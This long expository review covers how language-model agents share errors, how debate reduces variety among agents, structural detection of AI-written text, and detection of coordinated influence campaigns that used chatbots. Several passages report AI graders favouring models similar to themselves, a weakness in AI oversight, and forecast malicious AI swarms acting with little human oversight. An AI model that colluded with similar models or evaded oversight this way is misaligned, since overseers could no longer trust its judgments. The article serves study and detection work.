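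Some shared errors cancel when two groups are compared. If a model overstates support by 5 points among both men and women, its estimate of the gap between them will still be right. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites research on six models in which errors canceled when they affected two groups equally. That research also found that agreement between models could hide the errors they shared.

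### Uses that need an average and uses that need the spread

Ranking several chatbots or estimating the average effect of a message doesn't require a realistic set of simulated individuals, provided the simulation's errors are similar for each option. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found that simulated users can work fairly well for comparing chatbots. They collected 909 conversations in which people used AI assistants for math tutoring or writing documents, then had GPT-4o play the users. Adding a detailed profile of each user raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

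The profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was supposed to reproduce, so they would not be available for new users. The correlations also compare group averages, which smooth out individual differences. In a similar test, the trained simulator by Chen and colleagues ranked seven assistants by how often users left their contact details, and its ranking correlated at 0.955 with the ranking from human role-players.

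Other uses depend on the spread, such as estimating how many customers will be furious, finding groups with unusual needs or testing an agent against rare behavior. A correct average can be badly misleading for these uses. Suppose human and simulated scores both follow bell curves with the same average, but the simulated scores have only 39 percent of the variance, as within the groups in the computer questionnaire. About 2.3 percent of people would score more than two human standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.07 percent of simulated respondents. In samples of 1,000, that is about 23 people and probably at most one simulated respondent.

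## Groups of agents built from the same models

Developers often give a task to several AI agents in the hope that one will notice what another misses. The classic argument for doing so is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If voters are right more often than not and err independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority. Five independent agents that each answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly have a right majority about 84 percent of the time:

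10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five agents are right. If the agents are always wrong on the same questions, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. If they all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right about 77 percent of the time.

### Models that make the same mistakes

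*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

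Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three-quarters of those who get a question wrong choose the same option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two unrelated people who are both wrong will agree 59 percent of the time. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. Without human answers for comparison, the 60 percent doesn't show that models share more errors than people do. But for voting, the reason for the agreement hardly matters, since a wrong option that most agents choose will win.

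Accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right 81 percent of the time and make the same mistake 0.3 percent of the time, so they would agree on 81.3 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their agreement is 8.7 points higher than expected, out of a possible 18.7, which gives a similarity of about 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models that graded other models' answers also gave higher marks to models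 similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

Even unrelated models would tend to get the same questions wrong if some questions were harder than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* partly accounts for this. Its nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates at each of three levels of difficulty would have been right on about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

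Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 for two models from one family and 0.39 for two from different families. Half of the errors that all nine models shared were false reports of a contradiction, so the models may use a broader definition of contradiction than people do.

### The same answer by different routes

These studies compare answers, but agents may agree on an answer only because it is right. Their agreement doesn't show whether the group had one approach or several. Two agents that both solve a math problem correctly may have used the same algebra, or one may have used algebra and the other a diagram.

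Data analysis leaves a better record of how a result was reached, because analysts must choose which cases to include, what to control for and which statistical model to fit. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, with human research teams that had the same social science data. Human teams made 32 analytic choices that neither agent made, such as including Hungary, Poland and four other Eastern European countries. However, both agents always received the same prompt, while the human teams had worked under different assigned conditions. The count also depends on how many teams and runs the study included, since a larger group will contain more rare choices.

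Changing the prompt or model can lead agents to take more varied approaches. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied both, and its AI analysts chose different control variables, regression methods and ways of calculating uncertainty.

### What debate does to variety

In a typical debate, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents debated questions they had initially disagreed on. By the twelfth round, 94 to 99 percent of the groups were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent when the agents only reflected on their own answers. Among groups that began split two to one and were unanimous after three rounds, 73 to 83 percent had settled on the majority's original answer. That is only modestly above the 67 percent expected if each agent were equally likely to win over the other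 two.

Unanimity doesn't necessarily make the group more accurate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested agents on 4,900 difficult exam questions. On questions where they disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2 percent when agents reconsidered alone and 45.9 percent when they read the others' reasoning. But across all the questions, the majority was right 77.35 percent of the time either way. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and Satija, 2025) found that debate can even reduce accuracy, because agents abandon right answers to agree with their peers.

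These experiments record only answers, so a group could become unanimous while its members still reasoned differently. When agents come to share an opinion, they may have compromised or converged on one side. To distinguish these outcomes, *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, 2026) compares interacting agents with the same agents running alone and records how extreme their final positions are.

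Debate has a clearer effect on variety in creative tasks. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a small Qwen model debate research proposals, and a judge model picked one proposal from each debate. The researchers embedded the winners of five separate debates on the same prompt and computed their Vendi Score, a measure of variety that could range from 1 to 5. Increasing the debate from one round to five raised quality from 69.9 to 78.0 out of 100 and lowered the Vendi Score from 2.54 to 2.38. For practical problems, such as clearing up sawdust without a vacuum cleaner, quality rose from 67.5 to 79.4 and the Vendi Score fell from 1.50 to 1.40. In both tasks, quality rose a lot and variety fell slightly, although embeddings can't show how much of the lost variety was in the ideas.

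When agents within a debate become more alike, the results of separate debates don't necessarily become more alike. Nguyen and colleagues argue that they must, but each debate could end in complete agreement on a different idea. Results could also match when the agents in each debate disagree, if every debate contained the same five ideas and the judge always picked the same one.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents, all playing senior researchers, wrote 50 research proposals on each of 20 topics. The diversity of the proposals on each topic was measured with the Vendi Score, which averaged 3.13 when the agents spoke in turn and saw the whole discussion. When they first wrote down their ideas independently, the average was 2.67, and the score was lower on all 20 topics. This is possibly because agents writing alone all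 start from the ideas the model produces most often, while a conversation can follow an unusual first remark. The two procedures also differed in other ways, such as when the group's leader spoke. The paper still recommends independent writing, partly because it made the early discussion more varied.

Nguyen and colleagues increased variety between debates by giving each agent a different style of thinking and showing it only the two answers least like its own. The Vendi Score for research proposals rose from 2.47 to 3.04 with two rounds of debate. Some of the new answers were useless. When one group was asked how to carry an antique lamp using a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap, it wrote a meditation on the relationship between object and container.

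### Different roles or different models

Agents in a group can differ in their prompts, as when one plays a mathematician and another a logician, or in their underlying models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in groups of 2 to 16 agents, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers embedded each agent's full reasoning and computed an effective number that is mathematically identical to the Vendi Score. The table shows the results when agents voted without debating. The first two columns of figures are for ARC, a test of school science, and the last is the best average accuracy across tests for any group size.

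| Group | Accuracy on ARC | Diversity of reasoning on ARC | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 81.3% | 1.20 | 65.5% |
| Same model, different roles | 81.5% | 1.35 | 66.0% |
| Different models, same prompt | 83.8% | 1.25 | 71.5% |
| Different models and roles | 87.5% | 1.52 | 76.9% |

Giving agents roles made their reasoning more diverse than mixing models did, but roles alone hardly improved accuracy. An agent told to be a careful logician may describe the same steps in a logician's vocabulary, which would change the embedding but not the approach. Mixing models changed the text less but improved accuracy more, perhaps because different models fail on different questions.

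Yang and colleagues also computed diversity among only the agents that answered correctly. It rose from 1.18 in uniform groups to 1.48 in groups with different models and roles, so agents that agreed on an answer explained it in more varied ways. Finding out whether they took different steps would require comparing the steps.

The accuracy figures for single-model groups are averages over the three models, so a mixed group may beat that average without beating the best single-model group. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several outputs from one strong model often worked better than combining outputs from different models, particularly when the models varied in quality.

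For creative tasks, mixing models appears to add more variety than assigning roles does. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, research proposals from debates among agents with different professional roles had Vendi Scores of 2.58 and 2.70, depending on the model, compared with 3.29 from debates among five models from different families. For the practical problems, the scores were 1.53 and 1.68 with roles and 2.63 with mixed models. Debate still reduced variety in the mixed groups, which scored 3.41 for proposals and 2.89 for practical problems when the judge chose among their first answers. Some of the variety added by mixing may be in style, since model families differ in layout and phrasing. The roles were also the same in every debate, so they would add little variety to the final results if one role usually won.

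### Groups of agents and groups of people

Adding agents to a group barely increases the variety of its ideas. When Chen and colleagues increased their groups from three agents to seven, the average Vendi Score for 50 proposals on one topic rose only from 3.09 to 3.32. They divide these scores by the number of agents and conclude that each agent's contribution fell by more than half. But this ratio has no clear meaning, because each group wrote one proposal per session and the maximum score was therefore 50 for groups of any size.

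Their ranking of different kinds of groups is also uncertain. When they pooled the proposals on all 20 topics, agents playing first-year doctoral students scored 8.1 and agents playing senior researchers scored 5.6. Within single topics, in the experiment where agents spoke in turn, the students scored lower than the senior researchers, at 2.2 compared with 3.1. The second comparison is more relevant to whether a group brings several approaches to one problem.

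Most comparisons with people use collections of separate contributions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares product ideas from models and students. The models' ideas were much less diverse when each came from an independent session, a setup that resembles asking many students for one idea each. The sessions all start from the same model, so they lack the different experiences that students bring to the task. Variety improved substantially when people chose the problems and the model only had to find new solutions.

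*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts ideas into categories, which reflect structure more closely than embeddings do. A model that generated ten ideas for each of 83 simulated participants covered 23 categories in 85 different combinations. Instructions to think step by step raised these figures to 27 and 152, and adding ordinary personas raised the number of combinations to 240. The same instructions barely changed how quickly people reached new categories.

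The participants in these collections did not talk to one another, so the results don't show whether discussion narrows ideas more among agents than among people. Discussion can hinder people too. Chen and colleagues cite research in which brainstorming groups produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, partly because people can't develop their own ideas while listening to others.

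### When sameness helps

Agents sometimes need to make the same choice without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, which are options that stand out enough for people to expect one another to choose them. Suppose two agents must save their work in the same folder and have ten to choose from. They will match 10 percent of the time if both choose at random, but at least 81 percent of the time if each chooses the folder named "results" 90 percent of the time.

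Shared conventions also make agents easier to combine. An agent that merges reports from twenty others can work more reliably if every report lists findings and doubts in the same order. Developers can learn more about the whole group by testing one member. The same habits become a problem when agents should divide the work, because they may all start with the most obvious task and leave the others undone.

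### Agents on a social network of their own

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers observe agents outside the laboratory. By February 8, it had 290,251 posts by 38,830 accounts and about 1.8 million comments, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Those totals exclude the most extreme repetition, posts that appeared verbatim more than 1,000 times.

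*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles toward the general behavior of their training data, and shifted their content toward whatever had received upvotes. The drift could make agents more alike because they have a common origin, and the shift toward upvoted content could do so because they interact. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all interactions. This measures who gets attention, so agents with very different arguments could produce the same pattern.

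Human involvement makes all these observations hard to interpret. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that anyone with the right access key could post as an agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. People could make the agents look more varied by giving them different instructions, or more uniform by running many accounts from one script. A thousand similar posts could therefore come from one person, from agents imitating a popular post, or from unconnected agents that use the same model.

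## Detecting AI-written text and coordinated activity from structure

When a platform or public agency receives a thousand similar messages, it may want to know whether a model wrote them, which model, and whether the accounts behind them are acting together. Models' structural habits can help answer the first two questions, but they are much weaker evidence of coordination, because unconnected people may be using the same model.

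### Did a model write it?

The method that Russell and colleagues developed for fiction also works on company blogs. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) collected 2,250 posts from 268 company websites, all published before ChatGPT's release. The five models from the fiction study wrote 11,250 new versions, again from briefs inferred from the human texts. Madler asked 203 questions about every post, 27 on style and 176 on what Madler calls structure, such as whether the post states its thesis before the first section. Madler tested the classifier on posts from companies that were not in its training data.

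With only the 176 structural features, the classifier had a macro-F1 of 97.0 percent, compared with 88.1 percent with the style features. When each model reworded its own test posts without changing the claims, the macro-F1 with the structural features was still 96.1 percent.

The typical model-written post announces its thesis and plan, presents its subject as the modern replacement for an outdated way of working, and restates the thesis at the end. This restatement was 65 percentage points more common in the models' posts than in the human ones. People more often wrote short posts and mentioned historical dates or periods. The 176 features therefore include length and content as well as the order of an argument, though the score was nearly the same (96.9 percent) when the human and model-written posts had similar lengths. The human posts also varied more, with a spread 41 percent greater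 than that of the average model's posts, a larger difference than in the fiction study.

Two detectors based on wording and style made no mistakes on unedited posts, so structure wasn't needed to recognize them. The case for using structure is that earlier research cited by Madler found word-based detectors unreliable on edited text.

The test was easier than real use. The models wrote each post in a single pass, apart from the rewording, and the classifier had trained on text from the same five models. Madler did not test posts that people and models wrote together. The human posts date from 2022 or earlier and the model-written ones from August 2026, so the study can't show whether people who now read AI text every day still write so differently from models.

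Madler also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the operator of Sitefire, a product for making web pages more visible in AI search answers. Two people with ties to the company checked the model's answers, but for only 12 posts. Their own answers closely matched the model's, with an agreement of 0.95 after correction for chance.

The reported counts imply that the classifier attributed 20 of the 290 human test posts, or 6.9 percent, to a model and missed only 9 of the 1,450 model-written posts. If an editor checked 1,000 posts, 100 of them written by models, the classifier would flag about 99 of the model-written posts and 62 of the 900 human ones at these rates, so people would have written 38 percent of the flagged posts. A stricter threshold might keep most human posts from being wrongly flagged, because the classifier ranked nearly all the model-written posts above the human ones.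 But it's unclear whether one threshold would suit other genres and newer models.

### Which model wrote it?

Madler also trained a classifier to identify the source of each post. It was right 68.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing among the six sources. Human posts were the easiest to identify, and accuracy on the model-written posts was roughly 64 percent.

GPT-5.4 was the easiest model to identify (F1 score of 0.79) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the hardest (0.54). In the fiction study, Claude had been the easiest, at 0.77. A model's structural patterns therefore seem to depend on genre, and a classifier trained on stories may not identify the same model's blog posts.

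The classifier can only choose among its six sources, so it would misattribute text from any other source. Some providers instead add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their own models' text. Anthropic introduced one in August 2026 that, according to Madler, survives light editing but not heavier rewriting. Even a correct attribution does not show who used the model or why.

### Why matching structures are weak evidence of coordination

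Accounts are coordinated if they follow a common plan, whether a person or an AI writes their posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) points out that a large volume of AI-generated political content does not necessarily come from a coordinated group of agents.

*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that detection usually relies on the assumption that legitimate users behave somewhat differently from one another, so a group of accounts without such differences looks suspicious. The assumption is less safe when independent users have the same model write for them.

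A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. For two accounts whose posts have the same structure, it is

likelihood ratio = P(match, if both belong to one campaign) / P(match, if they are unrelated)

Suppose posts match in 90 percent of pairs from one campaign, 60 percent of pairs of unrelated people who use the same model, and 5 percent of pairs of unrelated people who write their own posts. These figures are invented. The table shows how the ratio changes as more of the unrelated pairs use the same model.

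| Unrelated pairs who use the same model | Unrelated pairs that match | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 18 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 8.6 |
| 40% | 27% | 3.3 |
| All | 60% | 1.5 |

A structural match is 18 times as likely between two texts from a campaign as between texts by two people who each write their own, but only 1.5 times as likely as between texts by two independent users of one model. If even a tenth of unrelated pairs use the same model, the first ratio falls by more than half.

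The conclusion also depends on how common campaigns are. If 1 pair of posts in 100 belongs to a campaign, the odds before anyone compares the posts are 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 18 gives 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 percent. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives a probability of 1.5 percent, barely higher than the original 1 percent.

More matches between the same two accounts may add little evidence of a campaign. If two people use the same model in the same way, one match between them makes further matches likely. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from ten matches, at 1.5 each, would favor a campaign by 58 to 1, but this would greatly overstate the evidence because the matches aren't independent.

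An analyst therefore needs evidence that a shared model would not explain, such as timing, links between accounts or an unusual shared target. Suppose the two accounts also post within five minutes of each other, which happens in 50 percent of campaign pairs and 1 percent of unrelated pairs. The ratio for timing is 50, and combining it with the ratio of 1.5 for structure raises the probability of a campaign to 43 percent. If the accounts also opened in the same week, which is true of 40 percent of campaign pairs and 2 percent of unrelated pairs, the probability rises to 94 percent.

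This calculation assumes that timing, structure and opening dates are independent of one another, both among campaign pairs and among unrelated pairs. Breaking news can violate this assumption because it prompts unrelated people to write about the same subject within the same few minutes.

In *TeleTwin*, a simulation of the messaging service Telegram (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), one language model wrote the posts for every channel. The researchers measured how often pairs of channels posted messages with similar meanings within a few hours of each other, adjusting for how much each channel posted. Without any campaign, the median score was 0.14 for real channels and 6.1 for simulated ones. Ordinary channels that share a model would therefore look coordinated to a detector that uses this score.

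When the researchers added campaigns to the simulation, a threshold that caught 80 percent of the campaign channels also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones. This is an extreme case because all the simulated channels reacted to the same news reports, while real users of one model would read different things and give it different instructions. The campaign channels also posted more unrelated material than those in the tests with real data, which made them harder to find. The detector compared meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how often structures would match.

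### What exposed documented campaigns

Templated campaigns are older than modern language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments built from one template, with the same phrases in the same order but different synonyms. In 2021, the New York attorney general's office concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student who supported the rules had submitted another 7.7 million under invented names. The template suggested a common source, but investigators had to establish who was responsible and whether the people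 named had consented.

Language models removed the need for such an obvious template. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss then told the agency what he had done.

The table covers four more recent campaigns. Their sources, in order, are Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) from Alethea, a commercial security firm.

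| Campaign | Signals |
|---|---|
| About 70 fake local news sites run by a French advertising agency | Near-identical articles within three minutes, shared hosting, sites registered within ten weeks, commenting accounts mostly created in the same two months |
| "Tech and Tariffs", from China | New accounts with few followers that reposted one another and quoted the same post within hours |
| "International Burke Institute", from Russia | Prompts in Russian, copied articles, phrases translated literally from a Slavic language |
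| Doppelgänger, from Russia | Posts in synchronized waves, more than 1,000 accounts mostly created on one day, links that led through one server to three cloned news sites |

Similar content mattered most for the fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On September 11, 2025, sites in the network published almost the same article about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, with the tone adjusted for different regions. The network also wrote versions of the same story with opposite ideological slants. Comparing the order of events might link two such versions even though their opinions differ. But independent newspapers often rewrite the same agency report, so the timing and shared hosting were better evidence of a single operator.

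In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, comparing AI-written text would have missed part of the network. Some accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data, and none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to the campaign through their reposts and the post that accounts from both groups quoted. One account in the campaign had also shared images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to connect the two operations.

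AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack, because they can see what operators ask their models to write. KPBS (2025) reported that a Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT to write both posts and the comments on them. On a social network, the comments could have passed for a real discussion. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors.

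A covert campaign can also publish work written by people. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the same Russian operation ran a research center in Latin America, and much of what the center published was apparently original research by local employees. The employees seem not to have known who was behind the center. A detector of AI text would rightly have flagged little of their research, since they had written it in good faith.

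These cases can't show how reliable each signal is, because campaigns that nobody detected are missing from the reports. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by adding campaigns with known members to real Telegram data. Detectors that relied on one obvious signal, such as identical text, worked only on campaigns that had that signal. A detector that looked for text with similar meaning found every one of the more active campaigns, including bilingual ones, but did not reliably find the least conspicuous campaigns.

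In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect future campaigns to be harder to detect. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. Much of the paper is a forecast, and the campaigns in the table still relied on human operators. The researchers recommend continuous monitoring for statistically unlikely coordination, with public audits of the detectors. They prefer this to judging whether posts are true, which would require someone to decide what counts as misinformation.

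### False accusations and form letters

Ordinary groups can behave much like coordinated campaigns. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends, memes and shared identities also lead many people to act alike at the same time. Comparing accounts in pairs adds to the risk of false positives, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs. If none of the accounts are coordinated and 5 percent of pairs match by chance, about 25,000 pairs will match.

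False accusations can also fall mainly on particular communities. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the threshold of a detector that looks for similar meaning low enough to catch 80 percent of the channels in the Telegram campaign that was hardest to detect. At that threshold, it also flagged 16.6 percent of ordinary channels. Among these ordinary channels, it flagged 30 percent of those with alternative views of geopolitics and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones.

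A detector based on shared words had a different bias. During the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 8 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Some of these groups are too small to give precise rates. Channels that relayed the same news agencies or repeated one another were the most likely to be flagged, which plausibly explains the pattern.

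People persuaded by a campaign can look like members of it. In two runs of the Telegram simulation, the detector flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels. In each run, 11 of these had restated the campaign's claims in their own posts. Content similarity can't distinguish the organizers from their audience, but the order in which accounts took up a claim might help.

A campaign may also adopt an argument that many people already make. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes Chinese operators who posed as Americans and blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. Real residents have the same concern, so a filter for this argument would flag many of them too.

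Schroeder and colleagues warn that people can easily discredit someone by falsely calling them a bot. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined viral claims that strikes on the Russian company Yandex's data centers had silenced Russian bots. The claims involved Germany's AfD party, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika, which analyzes online networks, found no notable decline in activity.

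Form letters are the hardest legitimate case for detection, because their senders really are coordinated. Suppose an advocacy group gives 5,000 members the same three talking points, and each member asks a chatbot to turn them into a letter to a public agency. The letters are worded differently but make the same arguments in the same order and arrive on the same weekend. Structure, timing and target all match, yet every letter comes from a real person who agrees with it. Some members may have used the chatbot because they write poorly in the agency's language or have little time.

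These signals can therefore show that the letters were coordinated, but not that they were deceptive. To find deception, the agency would have to check whether the people named exist and approved their letters, for example by contacting a random sample of them. If they did, the agency could treat the letters like signatures on a petition, counting every supporter but considering the shared arguments only once.

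*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing bot detectors on harmless users who post as often as bots do, because random samples of users make detectors look more accurate than they are. Tests of structural detectors should similarly include form letters from real people and posts by unconnected users of the same model.
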